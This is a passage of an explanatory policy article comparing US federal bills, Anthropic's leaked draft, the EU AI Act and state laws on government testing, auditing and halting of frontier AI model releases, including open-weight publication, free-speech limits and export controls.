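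| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Lack of approval | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | No review period reported |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Unacceptable danger, judged against government standards | Commerce Secretary | No review period reported; most rules start after 18 months |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | Imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | Commerce Secretary | Yearly audits in the July version |
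| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request | Evaluators must report an imminent risk within 72 hours |

The details could still change a good deal. SAFE is a discussion draft, and Anthropic's proposal is a private draft that leaked. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, but the full text was still not public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

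The American AI Security Act has the most precise timetable. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. They would also have to provide information on its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

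MONITOR and FRONTIER both rely on independent organisations, rather than government agencies, to do the testing. Government testers can use classified information that private evaluators can't, but the NSA's main expertise is in computers and communications, so it would need help from other agencies to judge a biology test. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see a model much earlier than government or private testers usually do now.

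### What if the review isn't finished in time?

Under the American AI Security Act, a developer may release its model if the government misses its review deadline. Under a licensing law with no such provision, the developer would have to wait. The difference could be large if the reviewers are short of staff. Suppose, as an invented example, that the NSA can review two models at a time and takes the full 60 days for each, which allows about 12 reviews a year. If developers submitted 15 models in a year, three could be released unreviewed under the Act, but a licensing law would hold them until they were reviewed. Developers release new models every few months, and a rule that also covers substantial modifications could quickly add to the queue.

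Automatic permission puts pressure on the government to finish and prevents officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. It also rewards a developer for being slow to hand over documents, unless the clock stops while the NSA waits for them. Automatic refusal gives the developer a strong reason to cooperate but lets an underfunded agency hold up the whole industry. Automatic permission is especially risky for open weights, because a review finished a week after publication would be of little use. One compromise would allow the release of closed models when time runs out but require a completed review before anyone publishes weights. None of the five proposals is reported to do this.

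### How much danger must the government show?

Much of the disagreement is over what the government must prove, and to whom. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. Anthropic's draft uses almost the same figures, but it would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before suspending a model, whereas FRONTIER would let the Commerce Secretary suspend one in an emergency.

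The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) also had a test for everyday decisions that resembles drug regulation. It treated a developer's precautions as acceptable if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This test is more flexible than a fixed limit, but two honest evaluators could disagree about the benefits of a model that nobody has used yet. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the revised FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three congressional bills it compares, because the bill sets no binding federal safety standards. The paper also reports that the revision adds AI systems that improve themselves to the bill's list of catastrophic risks.

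SAFE would go furthest. Its evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff used it, which answers METR's objection that testing just before public release comes too late. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs wrote the bill with Republican Celeste Maloy, making it the only one of those three bills with backers from both parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but the bill's weakness is that most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the current pace, each leading company might release several new models in that time.

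Anthropic's draft bill is the most protective of developers. It builds on a framework Anthropic published in June, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The framework would apply only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending one.

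Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. In June, officials needed only a letter to make Anthropic switch off Fable 5. To get a court order under the draft, they would have had to convince a judge that a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent. Anthropic would have replied that the Amazon researchers' method added little to what attackers could already do, and it probably would have won, at least on the public evidence.

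That is a defect only if the suspension was justified. A judge would protect companies from the kind of erratic decision the senators complained about. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The word "imminent" may be a bigger problem than the judge, because someone who downloads a model's weights might spend months fine-tuning it before an attack. Even a grave risk from open weights might therefore not count as imminent on the day of release.

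### Will any of this become law?

Bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That helps Trahan and Gottheimer, but a Republican president can still veto their bills. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models but considers their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

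Members of Congress have other plans. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, has drafted a bill on catastrophic risks with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is the clearest about open weights. It would require testing by the Energy Department and fine companies for each day they didn't comply. It would also treat an open-source release as a deployment, so no developer could publish a covered model's weights without taking part in the testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

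### External auditors by 31 December

Without waiting for Congress, the White House's SI Force, a task force on "super intelligence", has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues.

No federal statute on frontier AI requires such an audit, so the deadline seems to depend on the companies' cooperation and on White House pressure, which may be considerable after the events of June. But the deadline is only for hiring an auditor. It doesn't require the auditor to finish any work before a release, and nobody has reported that auditors will have the power to stop one. An audit may also cover something quite different from what a red team tests, since a company can pass an audit of its procedures even if its model has a serious flaw that they failed to catch.

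The deadline could still matter for later laws. MONITOR, FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft all assume that enough qualified evaluators exist, which is doubtful at present. If the largest developers all have to hire auditors in the same month, they may create a market for auditing or compete for the few groups that already do this work.

### The European Union

Developers don't need approval to release a model in the EU either, but the law requires them to test the most powerful ones. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER bill. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, with adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks, but the developer can do all of this with its own staff.

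The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds outside testing. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. They can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one that has already been through the process. They can also skip it if they searched early and found nobody qualified, though they must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is sensible when evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the commitment where testing is most difficult, such as for biological weapons.

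Signatories also promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They write the criteria themselves, so this part of the code works much like the companies' own safety policies. But under the code, a European regulator receives a report on the model, normally by the time of release, and can question it.

Under Article 92 of the Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when a developer's documents aren't enough or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. Under Article 93, it can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these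 enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

This power lets the Commission intervene, but the Commission has no fixed period before a launch in which to use it. A company could therefore release a model and learn of the Commission's concerns weeks later. That may be acceptable for a closed model, because the developer can still comply in full. The Commission can make the same demand of a developer that has published its model's weights, because the Act's open-source exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk. But copies that people had already downloaded would remain.

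### California, New York and Illinois

American states have passed laws of their own, mostly on disclosure:

| Law | Must the developer test? | Must outsiders audit? | Can the state halt a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | It must publish its approach to assessing catastrophic risks, and summaries of its results | No, but it must disclose what part outside evaluators played | No |
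| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar disclosure duties | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar disclosure duties | Yes, of the developer's own safety policy | No such power reported |

In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but the state dropped it when amending the RAISE Act to be closer to California's current law. Illinois then went further than both states by requiring audits, as Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* explains.

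One provision of SB 53 could work as a gate on releases. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation if a company doesn't follow its own. So if a company promises to halt at a certain threshold and then releases the model anyway, it has broken the law. The fine is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though a court case would also damage its reputation. The provision also gives companies a reason to promise less, since they can be fined for breaking each promise they make. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it gave other reasons, but any company would now have to consider this one. Audits like those in Illinois have the same limit as the provision, because an auditor can confirm that a developer follows its policy perfectly even when the policy is weak.

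California may soon go further. In November, it proposed measures including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to Hashim and colleagues.

Federal law could still override the states. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped them from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would override weaker state laws but keep stricter ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Business Today reports that Anthropic's draft would replace state rules in the same three areas, presumably including the audits in Illinois. The administration has also tried to restrain the states without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, the president told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The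 privacy group EPIC replies that a president can't cancel state laws by executive order. Until a court or Congress settles the question, developers have to comply with the states' rules.

### Would a licence to publish weights violate free speech?

A US law requiring permission to publish model weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which ban speech before it occurs. The challenge would depend on whether publishing weights counts as speech.

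The nearest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get an export licence before publishing his encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. But the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In 2001, another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. It reasoned that the government may regulate what a program does, separately from what it expresses.

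Weights seem closer to the DVD program. Programmers read source code to learn how something works, but nobody writes a model's billions of numbers by hand or can read them like a text. People publish weights mainly so others can run the model. But researchers do learn from studying weights, and publishing them is an established way to share scientific results. The Supreme Court hasn't decided the question. A narrow law aimed at hacking or weapons abilities would be easier to defend than one that covered every large model. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, has warned that excessive rules that don't reflect a model's risk could end up in court.

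The licensing procedure would also matter. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed film licensing only with safeguards. The censor had to decide within a short, fixed time and go to court to keep a film off the screen, and the court had to rule promptly. If judges applied that standard to model weights, Anthropic's draft would probably do best, since the government would have to prove its case to a judge. The American AI Security Act's fixed time limit would help it, while a licence with no deadline would be the most vulnerable. Some features that weaken the proposals as safety rules could therefore help them survive in court.

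### How far do export controls reach?

Export controls let the US government act without a new law, but they fit closed models better than open ones. The rules generally don't apply to software and technology that anyone can freely obtain. Model weights posted for anyone to download would normally fall outside them, unless the government wrote an exception, as it has for some encryption software.

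A Biden administration rule of January 2025 followed the same logic. It would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply, so Mills can describe the June letter to Anthropic as the first direct use of export controls on model weights.

The government might send a similar letter to a developer that was about to publish its weights. The exemption wouldn't yet apply, because the weights aren't freely available until they're published. But a letter that stopped an American company from publishing to the whole world, including Americans, would look much more like the licensing rule in Bernstein's case than like an ordinary limit on exports.

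The legal basis is uncertain even for closed models. Anthropic's foreign customers used Fable 5 through the company's servers and never received the weights. In its older guidance on cloud computing, the Commerce Department generally did not treat using software remotely as exporting it. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, so a court had little time to consider whether they were lawful. Another company might challenge such a letter.

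### Models released abroad

The United States can regulate a foreign developer that does business there. The July version of FRONTIER covered any company, wherever it was based, that was in interstate or foreign commerce and had trained a large enough model. The EU's AI Act likewise applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market. Neither the United States nor the EU can physically stop a company in China from posting weights on a Chinese website.

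Governments have more control over what happens after a release. They can order companies in their own territory to stop hosting a model, as MacCarthy suggests, or forbid businesses to use it. The US Commerce Department did something similar with ordinary software in 2024, when it banned sales of antivirus programs made by the Russian company Kaspersky under rules against risky technology from foreign adversaries. Applying such a ban to model weights would raise the free-speech question again, this time for Americans who want to download them.

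Current proposals are more modest. The China FIREWALL Act, which Gottheimer introduced with the Republican Nick LaLota, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, MeriTalk reports. This could protect federal systems from a hidden flaw in a Chinese model, but it would not stop a criminal from using the same model to attack those systems.
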